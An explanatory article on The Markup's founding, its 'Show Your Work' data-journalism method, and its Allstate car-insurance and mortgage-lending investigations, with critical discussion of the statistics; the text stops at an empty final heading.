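# The Markup's 2020 launch and its "Show Your Work" method of data journalism

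## The Markup's founding, its 2020 launch and its method

The Markup is an American nonprofit newsroom that investigates how companies and governments use technology. It began publishing on 25 February 2020 with an investigation of how Allstate priced its car insurance, and since 2024 it has belonged to CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation in California. It practises data journalism, in which reporters analyse datasets as well as drawing on interviews and documents. Many of its stories concern algorithms, the rules by which software decides what a customer pays or which emails a reader sees first. Companies seldom disclose these rules, so reporters have to infer them from results, and they can make mistakes that an ordinary reader would never notice. Whenever it can, The Markup therefore publishes the data and code behind a story, along with a methodology, a technical article that explains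 the analysis. The methodologies appear in a series called Show Your Work.

### Founding and the 2019 dispute

Julia Angwin, a reporter, and Jeff Larson, a data journalist and programmer, worked out much of the approach at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. There they showed that Facebook let advertisers aim ads at "Jew haters" and keep housing and job ads from people of certain races and ages. They also investigated racial bias in software that courts use in criminal sentencing. Angwin told Schmidt (2018), in *Watch out, algorithms*, that their team consisted of the two of them, a half-time programmer and an occasional researcher. She wanted a newsroom of 20, which was more than ProPublica could easily take on. She and Larson left in April 2018 without having raised any money.

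Sue Gardner, who had run the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, joined them as third founder and executive director. By September 2018 they had raised about $23 million. Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-ads site Craigslist, gave $20 million through his philanthropy. The Knight Foundation gave $2 million, and other journalism funders supplied the rest. Angwin estimated the money would last about four years. The founders ruled out advertising and corporate or government money.

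They first planned to start publishing in early 2019, then in July. On 22 April 2019 Gardner dismissed Angwin by email, and Larson took over as editor-in-chief. Five of the seven editorial staff resigned the next day. Angwin had already given her account in a letter to Newmark, which the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) printed in full in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019). She wrote that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" and not a "publication", scored job candidates more highly the more hostile they were to technology companies, and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire".

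Gardner denied all of this. In The New York Times' *Julia Angwin Is Out as Editor of New Tech Watchdog Site* (2019), she said the mission had not changed and that The Markup was "pure and simple, a news outlet". She said she had asked candidates for their views partly to find out how much they knew, and that the headline had come up as a hypothetical in a conversation about tone. Her complaint was about Angwin's management. In CJR's *Here’s what happened inside The Markup* (2019), she said that Angwin had hired three people by December when the plan called for seven, and had resisted performance reviews. Angwin replied that she had never refused reviews and that Gardner had never told her how to improve. Jon Keegan, one of the journalists who resigned, called the account of Angwin's failings "completely inaccurate".

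The public evidence does not settle who was right. Gardner showed CJR the spreadsheet of candidates, but she and Angwin described its purpose differently. All three founders wanted results. In their 2018 mission statement, from the period when they got on, they promised to "raise the cost of bad behavior and spur reforms", and Larson quoted those words when he denied that anything had changed. To the extent that the quarrel was about journalism, it seems to have been about whether a reporter may start from a judgment about the companies.

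Newmark and the other funders said they would reassess their support, and Gardner and Larson left within weeks. In August The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin would return as editor-in-chief, with Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer from BuzzFeed, as president. Both would answer to an independent board. The company had no such board in April, when one might have ruled on the dismissal. The Markup (2020) named the seven directors six days before the launch. One of them was also general counsel of Newmark's philanthropy. The newsroom's ethics policy bars donors and directors from seeing stories before publication.

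### The three steps

At the launch, *A Letter from TheMarkup.org Editor Julia Angwin* (Angwin, 2020) described the newsroom's way of working, called The Markup Method, in three steps: build, bulletproof, and show our work.

Building starts with a hypothesis, a statement that evidence could show to be false. Angwin explained the idea in her last newsletter for The Markup, in February 2023, with two claims about Facebook. She calls "Facebook is irredeemably bad" a hot take. No dataset could refute it or the "dumpster fire" headline, because nobody has said what would count against them. The claim that Facebook broke its promise to stop recommending political groups during the US presidential election is a hypothesis, because a reporter can check what Facebook recommended in that period. The Markup did check, and found that Facebook had broken the promise.

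Angwin argues that reporters should form a hypothesis before they turn to the data. Those who search a dataset for a story usually find something that is only interesting, whereas stories that hold someone to account begin with a tip or hunch, which the reporter then firms up through ordinary reporting. In most newsrooms, she had told Schmidt, reporters make the opposite mistake. They collect anecdotes and settle on a thesis, and only then go to the data desk and order numbers "like it's a hamburger". If the numbers contradict the thesis, a fight follows. More often nobody has the numbers, because the people rich enough to gather large datasets have little reason to gather evidence against themselves. Angwin wanted programmers and statistically trained staff on an investigation from the start, so that they could request public records, copy web pages automatically ("scraping") or run their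 own tests.

The Markup's *Issue #3* (2020) gives an early example. In the spring of 2018, some advocacy groups saw a sudden drop in the share of Gmail users who opened their emails. They suspected that Gmail was filing their messages under a side tab called "promotions". Google answered that no change in its algorithm would explain the drop. Angwin wrote that many outlets would have printed both statements and stopped. Her reporters instead opened a new Gmail account, using a fresh phone number and a browser that hides its user's identity. They signed up for the mailing lists of more than 200 politicians and groups and recorded for four months where the emails landed. Gmail sent half of the political email to promotions.

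The result supported the groups' suspicion about where their messages were going. It could not show that Google had caused the 2018 drop, because the test had no earlier period to compare with. Google also says that sorting depends partly on each user's behaviour. A blank account has no such history, so the result describes Gmail's default sorting rather than what any particular subscriber sees.

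Bulletproofing consists of two reviews before publication. For expert review, the reporters send the methodology to outside statisticians and subject specialists, who look for mistakes as academic referees do. The experts do not see the news story. Angwin notes that showing it to them would be a firing offence in most newsrooms, and a statistician does not need it to judge the statistics.

The more unusual practice is adversarial review, in which the newsroom sends its data, code and analysis to the company or agency under investigation and invites it to find errors. "They have the most incentive to show us where we are wrong," Angwin said in Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who’s watching big tech?* (2020). The subject often also knows things about its own system that no outside statistician could. But the review only works as a check if the subject engages with it. Allstate had the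 code for three months before the launch story appeared, answered none of the detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. Readers cannot tell whether a company stayed silent because it found no error or because its lawyers saw nothing to gain from a reply.

The Markup publishes a section on limitations with each analysis that passes review. Angwin sees this as a replacement for objectivity, which she thinks has led journalists to give two sides equal weight regardless of the evidence for each. In her view, reporters should instead say how much evidence there is and what is missing from it. For instance, the newsroom's later methodology on mortgage lending lists applicants' credit scores as missing because the government does not release them. The Markup's ethics policy also prohibits "p-hacking", which means running many tests and reporting only the ones that happen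 to come out well.

The third step is publication. The methodology sets out where the data came from, the statistical tests, the results, the limitations and the subject's response. The Markup puts the data and code in a public repository on the site GitHub, so anyone with the skill can rerun the analysis. If the reporters later find that they made a serious mistake, the policy requires them to correct it publicly.

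The Markup has always qualified its promise to publish with the words "whenever possible". Under its ethics policy, the newsroom weighs publication against people's privacy and safety and the need to protect sources, and reporters remove names and other identifiers they do not need. Angwin illustrated the danger to Nieman Lab with the case of Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor who went to prison after the FBI used clues on a printout shared by the news site The Intercept to identify her as its source. When the newsroom withholds data, outsiders can still criticise the reasoning in the methodology, but they cannot check the calculations.

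### Differences from conventional technology reporting

Before starting a project, reporters at The Markup filled out a checklist whose first item was how many people the problem affected, with novelty ranked lower. Angwin gives the example of Google filling its results page with its own products. Anyone who used Google had probably noticed this, so an editor looking for a scoop would have passed it over. The Markup spent nearly a year measuring it, on the grounds that the quality of Google's results matters to almost everyone.

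The same priorities explain what the newsroom left out. Nieman Lab told readers at the launch not to expect coverage of product launches, earnings calls or the day's security flaw. Gardner had complained in 2018 that technology coverage consisted largely of gossip, new gadgets and share prices, so the founders agreed on this. Most of the 19 staff worked in New York, and the two in California lived in Los Angeles. Angwin said they had deliberately not opened a bureau in Silicon Valley, because investigative reporters see an industry better from a distance. That is a judgement, and keeping this distance probably has a drawback, since reporters who live among engineers also hear things from them.

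Reporters normally send a company their findings and ask for comment, but The Markup also sends the calculation behind them. It is stricter about the replies it accepts, too. Under its ethics policy, it uses a spokesperson's statement only if the statement is on the record and attributable to a named person, not just to "the company". It treats a written statement marked "off the record" as on the record unless a reporter has agreed to that condition. This policy can leave a story without a company's reply, but the newsroom believes that spokespeople answer more precisely when their names are attached.

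This work is slow and expensive, and Angwin thought it a little absurd that journalists had to do it. In The Markup's *Our First Year* (2021), she compared her staff with airline reporters, who can request records from the Federal Aviation Administration and do not have to inspect the planes themselves. She wrote that no equivalent body oversees the large technology companies, so her newsroom inspected them itself.

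### What was not new

The idea of journalism as a kind of applied science is much older than The Markup, which acknowledges the debt by opening its ethics policy with a line from *Precision Journalism*. In that 1970s book, Philip Meyer urged reporters to adopt the methods of social scientists. He wrote that such journalism "leaves a trail where error can be detected and truth verified".

Other newsrooms had published such trails for years. OpenNews' *What "Open" Really Means for 538, Vox, and The Upshot* surveyed the practice in 2014 and found that ProPublica and the Guardian already tended to release datasets with their articles. The Upshot, a section of The New York Times, put the code of its Senate forecasting model online on its first day. FiveThirtyEight, the statistics site that Nate Silver edited, had released data for several articles, but critics wanted more. One of them, Brian Keegan,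 tried to replicate the site's analysis of how films fare financially when they pass the Bechdel test, which checks whether female characters talk to each other about something other than a man. FiveThirtyEight thanked him and released the dataset. His attempt to check a newsroom's numbers from outside came six years before The Markup's launch.

BuzzFeed News went further in an investigation of employers who abused foreign workers on seasonal visas. Jeremy Singer-Vine, the BuzzFeed News data editor, describes the process in OpenNews' *What We've Learned About Sharing Our Data Analysis*. The newsroom published its data, methods and code on the same morning as the article, and linked each statement based on a calculation to the relevant code. Singer-Vine had also talked through the analysis with experts at the Department of Labor, which maintained the data. He makes an exception for sensitive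 information, similar to The Markup's, and recommends publishing a detailed methodology in those cases.

The Markup's contribution was narrower than its description of itself as "a new kind of media organization" suggests. It took practices that individual desks had followed when they had time, including some of Angwin's from ProPublica, and made them routine for a whole newsroom. It also gave the subject of an investigation the working files before publication, a step that does not appear in the accounts of FiveThirtyEight or BuzzFeed News.

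### Hello World and the refusal to track readers

The newsroom also explained its investigations by email, in a newsletter now called Hello World. The launch-day issue, The Markup's *Newsletter* (2020), has the heading "The Markup Newsletter - Issue #2", and the issue of 7 March 2020 still used only the newsroom's name. By 5 June 2021, in The Markup's *We Want Your Feedback* (2021), Angwin was calling it Hello World. The online archive doesn't show when the name changed between those dates, because it now lists every issue under the later name.

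The newsletter went out weekly for its first years. Some issues explained how the staff had done an investigation. The launch-day issue went through the three steps using Allstate as the example, and the first-anniversary issue compared seven techniques that reporters had used to examine algorithms. Other issues were interviews with experts, including Danielle Citron on intimate privacy and Meredith Whittaker on the political fight over encryption.

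Sending the newsletter without tracking its recipients was hard. DataEthics.eu's *New Media Pledge* quotes Angwin's explanation of how newsletters normally track people. The sender embeds a tiny transparent image, different for each recipient. When someone opens the message, the email program fetches that image from the sender's server, and the sender can see from the request who opened it, and sometimes where and on what device. The Markup tested and rejected eight email providers over five weeks. One was Mailchimp, the largest, whose support pages said customers could turn tracking off, but Angwin found that they could not. Revue, a small Dutch company, finally agreed to build a version without tracking, which apparently no customer had requested before.

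The website follows the same rule. In *A Letter from the President*, Syed (2020) promised readers no tracking and no advertisements, because ads often carry tracking technology. Syed argued that a newsroom could not investigate the trade in personal data "while shackled to it". The Markup's current privacy policy rules out cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. It makes an exception for donations, where the outside payment processor may use its own tracking.

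Syed acknowledged that the newsroom would not know whether anyone opened the newsletter or how long they spent on a story. She planned listening sessions in several cities and, according to Nieman Lab, asked marketing professors how organisations had kept in touch with an audience in, say, 1985. Sixteen months in, Angwin compared writing the newsletter to giving a talk on Zoom without being able to see the audience, and sent readers a survey on a form her staff had built. The Markup said in August 2020 that it judged itself by impact, not clicks. It counted, for example, Iowa's changes to its COVID-19 website after a story on how badly such sites served blind and low-vision users. Editors could learn little from official responses like this about what subscribers thought.

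The archive of The Markup's *Hello World* now describes it as a "special edition" newsletter and lists only three issues from late January to mid-October 2026. Losowsky (2026), in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, described sorting through fake applications for an engineering post. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, obey a new state opt-out system. The most recent issue, The Markup's *What it takes for voters to be resilient against AI misinformation* (2026), is an interview with the political scientist Thessalia Merivaki.

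### The claim about trust

Angwin has said from the beginning that showing the work would make readers trust journalism more. In her launch letter, she set out to "rebuild trust in journalism, one dataset at a time". In her farewell to The Markup three years later, she said she had found that sharing datasets, code and methodologies "builds trust with readers".

She gives no figures for this, so the claim rests on her account. The closest evidence in the farewell is her remark that methodologies often draw more visits over time than the stories they accompany. There is no reason to doubt the remark, since the servers can count visits without identifying anyone, but visits measure only attention. A student, a rival reporter and a company lawyer looking for mistakes would all count the same. The newsroom's privacy rules also left it few ways to find out more, and the 2021 survey covered favourite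 topics and the length of the newsletter but not whether readers believed what they read.

Singer-Vine's case for publishing code, in OpenNews, depends much less on readers. He writes that the prospect of public scrutiny discourages reporters from cutting corners and makes them ask what an outsider might object to. He thinks this checks an analysis better than asking whether it looks right. If he is correct, the work improves before anyone opens the repository, even if most readers never learn that it exists.

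## The launch investigation: Allstate's car insurance prices

For its first story, The Markup tested whether Allstate based its car insurance prices partly on how likely each customer was to leave. Most American states forbid this. An insurer may charge a risky driver more than a safe one, but regulators call it "unfairly discriminatory" to charge two equally risky drivers different prices. Consumer groups had complained for years about "price optimization", in which an insurer charges more to customers who are unlikely to shop around, but they had trouble proving it because insurers treat their pricing formulas as trade secrets.

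### The Maryland filing

Aaron Sankin and Maddy Varner reported the story with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit consumer organisation. They went through hundreds of Allstate's filings with state regulators and found only one with prices for individual customers. Allstate had proposed new rates in Maryland in 2013, and regulators asked for more detail. In 2014 the company added a table covering 92,792 policyholders, which became part of the state's public database.

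Maryland rejected Allstate's plan in May 2014, but its public record lists the filing as "withdrawn" and omits the denial letter. Sankin requested the letter (*Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, 2019), and the agency replied that it had no such document. He wrote back with the letter's date and the names of five officials who had received it, and the newsroom eventually got a copy.

Allstate (2015) repeated the label in a letter to Louisiana regulators, writing that no state had disapproved the plan and listing Maryland among the withdrawals. A Maryland spokesman told The Markup (2020) that Allstate withdrew only after the state emailed its denial.

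### Three prices for each customer

The table lists three six-month premiums for each policy, using definitions Allstate gave the Maryland regulators. The current premium is what the customer was already paying. The indicated premium is the price from Allstate's new risk model, which the company considered more accurate than its old one. The selected premium is what Allstate proposed to charge. It almost always lies between the other two, because Allstate wanted to move customers towards the indicated price without shocking them into leaving.

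Allstate decided how far to move each customer's premium using two "retention models", which estimate how a customer will react to a price change. One estimated the chance that a customer would renew after getting a renewal letter, and the other estimated the chance that a customer would leave partway through a policy. The models used dozens of variables, such as the number of vehicles and the age of the youngest driver, and both included the current premium.

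Allstate then worked backwards from the selected premium, subtracting fixed expenses and dividing the rest by the premium its ordinary rating plan would have produced. The result was a multiplier called the Complementary Group Rating. Customers shared a multiplier if they lived in the same territory, had spent the same number of years with their previous insurer, and had an oldest driver with the same sex and birthdate. Few groups this narrow can have held more than one policy.

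The Markup illustrates the effect with two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County. One was paying $814.48 and needed a 21.8 percent increase to reach his indicated premium, but Allstate proposed 4.8 percent, or $39.17. The other was paying $2,617.42 and needed a 21.7 percent increase, and Allstate proposed 20 percent, or $522.45.

Neither man would have paid more than Allstate thought his risk justified. The unfairness is that the second man's price would have moved about 92 percent of the way to his indicated price, and the first man's about 22 percent. In the Louisiana letter, Allstate argued that the current and indicated premiums are both sound estimates of cost, so any price between them is sound too. But the company also conceded that if two customers had identical risks and lived in different territories, the one less likely to leave might get the larger increase. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's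 chief insurance actuary, told The Markup that this was "not cost-based".

### The regression and the three groups

The reporters had the prices but not the retention models, so they had to infer the pattern from the results. Varner ran the analysis, as Sankin told Brancaccio (2020), in *A peek into how car insurance pricing works*. It began with a linear regression, which looks for the straight-line formula that best predicts one number from others. The formula for the selected premium was roughly:

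selected = −$34.51 + 0.94 × current + 0.12 × indicated

Among customers with the same indicated premium, each extra dollar of current premium went with another 94 cents of selected premium. An extra dollar of indicated premium added only 12 cents. The formula accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in selected premiums. Any plan that changes prices slowly will produce new prices close to the old ones, so these results are weaker evidence than they look.

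The formula's errors, or residuals, were more useful. When the reporters plotted these differences between the actual and predicted values, they saw an odd cluster of customers, all with proposed increases above 9.5 percent. They then removed 70 policies whose zip codes did not appear in their census data and sorted the remaining customers into three groups.

| Proposed change | Policies | Share of customers |
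|---|---:|---:|
| Discount of at most 0.5%, or no change | 48,700 | 52.52% |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.50% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 1.97% |

Everyone in the large-increase group was already paying at least $1,883.97, more than double the median of $860.49 for all customers. The reporters concluded that customers above the $1,883.97 threshold who were due at least $381 more faced increases of up to 20 percent. Allstate capped the increase at about 5 percent for customers below the threshold.

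The rule had 200 exceptions, customers who met both conditions but got the lower cap. The news story uses one of them as an example, a 42-year-old woman who was paying $1,885.32 and was due a 62 percent increase but would have got 5 percent. It contrasts her with a woman of the same age who paid $3,610.58 and faced a 20 percent rise. The two were treated unequally, but the threshold cannot explain the difference because both were above it.

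The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders, but acknowledged in its methodology that the customers who stood to lose most were those Allstate thought it was already overcharging. Allstate owed them a median discount of $150.04 and proposed a median of $1.92. One customer was paying $6,149.75 against an indicated premium of $1,795.52 and would have saved $5.83. On average, the discount owed exceeded the discount proposed by $216.01. Across 48,700 policies, that comes to the $10.5 million in lost discounts that The Markup reported for the first six months.

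### The decision tree

As a second test, the reporters built a decision tree, a program that sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. They gave it the current premium, the gap between indicated and current premiums, the oldest driver's age and sex, the years with a previous insurer, and the income and racial majority of the zip code. They trained it on 80 percent of the policies and tested it on the remaining 18,544. It put 99.69 percent of those in the right group.

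They also published a confusion matrix, a table that compares the predictions with the actual groups:

| | Actually a discount or no change | Actually a small increase | Actually a large increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted discount or no change | 9,730 | 31 | 0 |
| Predicted small increase | 10 | 8,400 | 10 |
| Predicted large increase | 0 | 7 | 356 |

The Markup gives only the overall score, and the calculation here is an independent one from its table. Only 366 of the test cases were large increases, so a rule that never predicted one could still score about 98 percent if it sorted all the other cases correctly. Those cases were easy to sort because the tree's inputs included the gap between the indicated and current premiums, and Allstate almost always moved the price in the direction of that gap.

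The decision tree correctly identified 356 of the 366 large increases, or 97 percent, with only seven false positives. This is strong evidence that a few simple questions can reproduce what a complicated pricing system did to these customers.

The analysis is weaker evidence about the reasons for Allstate's pricing. The retention models used the current premium, but they also used the numbers of drivers and vehicles, which push a premium up. Some of the "big spenders" may have been families with several cars and a teenage driver. The analysis cannot separate the effect of the premium from the effect of such a household, because the Maryland table did not include the number of drivers on each policy.

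### Age, sex and neighbourhood

The reporters then compared the makeup of the three groups, counting a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 times. Customers aged 41 to 62 were the most likely to face large increases, probably because they already had the highest median premiums. Men were also more likely than women to face large increases. Young men, who often pay more for insurance, did not account for this difference, since only 11 of the men in the large-increase group were under 25.

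Older customers lost out mainly on discounts. About 71 percent of those aged 63 and over were due one. The median discount owed to this age group was $163.79, but the median Allstate proposed was $1.64.

Allstate's table did not include customers' race, so the reporters used the share of "nonwhite" residents in each policy's zip code as a proxy. The newsroom's later mortgage investigation had the race of individual applicants. Customers in zip codes where the nonwhite share was 75 percent or more were overrepresented in the large-increase group, while those in zip codes where it was below 25 percent were underrepresented.

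This finding describes zip codes, and it does not establish the race of the customers who faced large increases. Up to a quarter of the residents of a zip code in the top category are white, and Allstate's customers there may not resemble their neighbours. The comparison also did not control for customers' current premiums. If Allstate already charged more in these neighbourhoods, its treatment of expensive policies could have produced the pattern without any separate effect of location.

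### The reviews and Allstate's objection

Patrick McKnight of Sense About Science USA, a group that promotes the sound use of evidence, discussed the statistics with the reporters before publication. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Patty Born, who studies insurance regulation at Florida State University, commented on a draft of the methodology. Both reviewers were also sources for the news story, which quotes them as experts. Consumer Reports' statisticians also worked on the analysis.

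Allstate received the data, code and methodology in November 2019 and raised no specific issue with the statistics. Its spokeswoman said its rating plans complied with state law. She later called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading", saying Allstate had never put the Maryland plan into effect.

She was right that Maryland customers never paid these prices. All the losses in the analysis are hypothetical, as The Markup says, but that does not invalidate the calculations. On launch day The Markup replied that Allstate's plans in ten other states mentioned a retention model, and that the company had declined to explain why the findings would be irrelevant there. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin.

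That reply makes the Maryland plan worth studying, but it does not prove that drivers in those states faced the same thresholds. Allstate varies its models by state, and none of the other filings contained customer-level prices.

The Louisiana letter offers a partial comparison. Among customers there who were due increases of 20 to 25 percent, Allstate planned to raise premiums by no more than 5 percent for 8,383, by 15 to 20 percent for 1,879, and by an amount in between for only 666. The increases clustered much as they did in Maryland, but the table omits current premiums, so it does not show whether big spenders got the larger increases. Louisiana did not allow the plan either.

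### What a reader can rerun

The Markup's repository contains the original PDF tables, cleaned versions of them, Allstate's definitions of the columns and the census files. A Python program turns the PDFs into spreadsheets. Readers can skip that step and start with the analysis, which is written in R, a language for statistics. They may have to edit some file paths, and the instructions give two different names for the main R file.

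With these files, a reader can repeat the regression, rebuild the tree or try a different threshold. A reader can also look into a small inconsistency in the methodology, which lists 16,570 customers aged 63 or over but elsewhere puts them at 19.47 percent of the dataset, or about 18,050 people. A one-year difference in the age cutoff might explain the gap, and a reader can check this using the birthdates in the data.

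Nobody can rerun the retention models from the repository, because the public table does not give each customer's values for most of the inputs named in Allstate's filing. Outsiders can therefore test The Markup's description of the prices much more thoroughly than its explanation of how Allstate set them.

### Lawsuits and regulators

On the day of publication, Consumer Reports (2020) wrote to state insurance commissioners, asking them to oppose price optimization publicly and investigate it. At least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had already issued statements prohibiting the practice.

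Two months later, on 28 April, three current and former customers sued Allstate in federal court in Texas. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Shannon, Palacios and Corbello, 2020) cited the investigation and borrowed the phrase "suckers list". It separately alleged that Allstate kept loyal customers in older, more expensive insurance companies within the group. It also alleged that the Complementary Group Rating could raise a premium by as much as 850 percent. That is roughly the top of Allstate's table of possible multipliers, but the largest multiplier the company proposed to apply in Louisiana would have added 47 percent.

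An Allstate spokesman told The Markup that the complaint had no merit (*What Is “Suckers List” And Why Texas Drivers Sued Its Creator*, 2021). According to Law360's *Shannon et al v. The Allstate Corporation*, a judge declined in September 2024 to let the case proceed as a class action and ruled for Allstate before trial. Two of the plaintiffs appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (*Shannon v. The Allstate Corporation*).

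The Markup later reported that Michigan regulators were questioning Allstate's pricing over the same issues. Allstate had already answered a question from the state about price optimization in a letter (2014), more than five years before the investigation. In March 2024 Michigan told all property and casualty insurers that its law does not permit the practice, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Michigan warns price optimization is not permitted* (2024). The Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services says companies filing rates there must now attest that they do not use it.

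The largest sum at stake was in California, in a case that began in 2015, before The Markup launched. A federal court paused a customer's lawsuit in 2016 and referred the pricing question to the state's insurance commissioner. Expert testimony became public in early 2022, and The Markup reported it in *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*. An actuary for the state said Allstate had given smaller discounts to drivers with more than 39 years' experience, a group unlikely to shop around. Allan Schwartz, an actuary working for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, estimated the total overcharge at $1.03 billion for 2012 to 2021, according to the group's *Allstate Price Optimization*.

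Allstate denied ever using price optimization in California. The alleged method also differed from the Maryland plan because it used ordinary discounts instead of a personal multiplier. The testimony therefore cannot confirm The Markup's statistics, although it concerns the same suspected motive.

The two sides settled for $25 million, about 2.4 percent of Schwartz's estimate, and a federal court approved the deal on 22 May 2024. *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), by Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that represented the customers, says the settlement covered more than 1.2 million policyholders. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to use price optimization for car insurance in California. Top Class Actions, a website that lists settlements, estimated the payment at $12.40 a person.

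## The mortgage investigation and a later test with confidential data

The Markup's mortgage investigation of August 2021 used a federal dataset that, unlike Allstate's table, records each person's race, along with the lender's decision.

Emmanuel Martinez, the data reporter who ran the analysis, had already covered the subject at Reveal, another nonprofit newsroom. In 2018 he and Aaron Glantz reported racial gaps in mortgage denials in 61 metropolitan areas, after controlling for nine variables such as income and loan amount. Lenders objected that the analysis left out three factors they consider, none of which were in the public data: the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income), the combined loan-to-value ratio (everything borrowed against a home, divided by its value) and the credit score.

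In 2019 the government began to publish the two ratios, so Martinez could test the industry's objection that they explained the gaps. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* reports that the gaps remained when a model included both ratios. The test was fair because lenders had picked the variables themselves before anyone could see the result. But they had also named a third variable, the credit score, which was still missing.

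### From 17 million applications to 2.4 million

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most lenders to report every mortgage application to the government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the data and publishes a version without names or addresses. The 2019 file held more than 17 million applications to over 5,500 lenders.

The reporters kept only applications for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, from people buying a home to live in. They dropped withdrawn applications and approved ones that did not lead to a loan. They also removed more than 60,000 with a loan-to-value ratio above 100 percent. Some of those ratios may have been real, but the highest was over 61 million percent, and the reporters had no good way to tell true values from typing errors. These and other filters left 2,433,071 applications.

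They analysed these with a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several variables changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case a denial. The model had 17 variables, including the two ratios, income, age, the type and size of the lender and the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. Martinez and Kirchner's news story, *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms*, says the model held 17 factors steady, but race is one of the 17, so the comparison between races controls for 16. Another variable, "credit model", records which scoring software the lender used, not the applicant's score.

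### What the odds ratios mean

| Applicants | Odds ratio for denial, compared with White applicants |
|---|---:|
| Black | 1.8 |
| Native American | 1.7 |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 1.5 |
| Latino | 1.4 |

The methodology words these figures as "times as likely to be denied", which is not quite what they measure. The odds of a denial are the number of denials divided by the number of approvals. Suppose lenders deny 8 percent of White applicants. The odds are 8 to 92, or about 0.087. An odds ratio of 1.8 raises them to 0.157, which corresponds to a denial rate of about 13.5 percent. That is 1.7 times as many denials, not 1.8. (The example is an independent calculation, not The Markup's.)

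The difference is small when denials are rare, but it grows quickly as the odds ratio increases. The methodology reports that applicants with debt-to-income ratios of 50 percent or more were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy ratios. If lenders denied 8 percent of the healthy group, a rate 45.6 times as high would be 365 percent. The figure is actually an odds ratio, so it implies a denial rate of about 80 percent, ten times the healthy group's rate.

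Denial rates do jump at a debt ratio of 50 percent. In public data for 2018 to 2024, García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, found denial rates of 8 to 10 percent for most debt ratios below 50 percent and above 80 percent for ratios over 60. This suggests a weakness in The Markup's model, which put everyone at 50 percent or more in one category. If Black applicants in that category were more often above 60 percent, their heavier debts would show up in the model as a racial gap. The public file separates ratios of 50 to 60 percent from those above 60, so anyone can check this.

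### The 89 metropolitan areas and seven lenders

The reporters ran a similar model for 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Most had too few applications, and the model fitted others poorly, which left 128. In 89 of these, they found a "statistically significant disparity" for at least one group. Statisticians normally use "significant" for any result that chance would seldom produce, even a small one. The Markup also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, which it describes as a group being 50 percent more likely to be denied. The areas around Fort Lauderdale and Las Vegas were not counted because their gaps, though reliable, were smaller.

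The definition is unusual, but it makes the total of 89 more conservative. The threshold for statistical significance was looser than in the Allstate analysis, at one in 20 instead of one in 10,000. By a rough independent estimate, testing four groups in 128 areas could produce about 13 disparities against applicants in these groups by chance, while The Markup reported 166. It found disparities for Black applicants in 71 areas, Asian/Pacific Islander applicants in 55, Latino applicants in 39 and Native American applicants in one. Among the ten largest areas, Chicago had the widest gap for Black applicants, with an odds ratio of 2.5.

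The reporters also named seven lenders whose odds ratios for Black or Latino applicants were 2 or more. All seven said they followed the law. Fairway Independent Mortgage said its own analysis controlling for credit found no significant disparities. Movement Mortgage made a similar claim but gave no specifics. The lenders have credit scores that outsiders lack, but readers cannot check an analysis described in one sentence.

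### The dispute over credit scores

Lenders report credit scores to the CFPB, which removes them from the public file to protect applicants' privacy. It also removes automated underwriting systems' recommendations on whether to approve a loan, but leaves in the name of the system used. The most common systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

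The Markup acknowledges the missing credit scores in the limitations section of its methodology and gives good reasons to worry about their absence. Among applicants for conventional loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, Black applicants had a median score of 724, about 35 points below the median for White applicants. Lenders cited credit history in 33 percent of their denials of Black applicants and 21 percent of their denials of White applicants.

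The newsroom sent its methodology to four trade groups before publication. Unlike Allstate, they responded to the substance of the analysis, and The Markup printed their objections. All four said the analysis should have included credit scores and credit histories and should not have been limited to conventional loans. On the day the story appeared, the Mortgage Bankers Association called the reporting "clearly biased in its premise" in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*. It argued that leaving out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) gave an incomplete picture, because those loans are meant to help borrowers with low scores and small down payments.

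Angwin replied three days later in The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) that none of the groups had pointed to a flaw in the computations. That was a useful result of the review, but it did not answer the objection, which was about a missing variable. Her better argument was that the CFPB had found higher denial rates for people of colour even with credit scores held constant. This shows that scores alone do not explain the gaps, but it does not show how much would remain in a model that controlled for scores, both ratios and everything else together.

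The Markup also said the CFPB withheld the scores "in part due to the mortgage industry's lobbying", as quoted in Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021). The story text carried by News 12 adds that trade groups, including the Mortgage Bankers Association, had opposed even the collection of the new data. This is a fair criticism of the trade groups, but the scores could still matter to the analysis.

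### The test with confidential data

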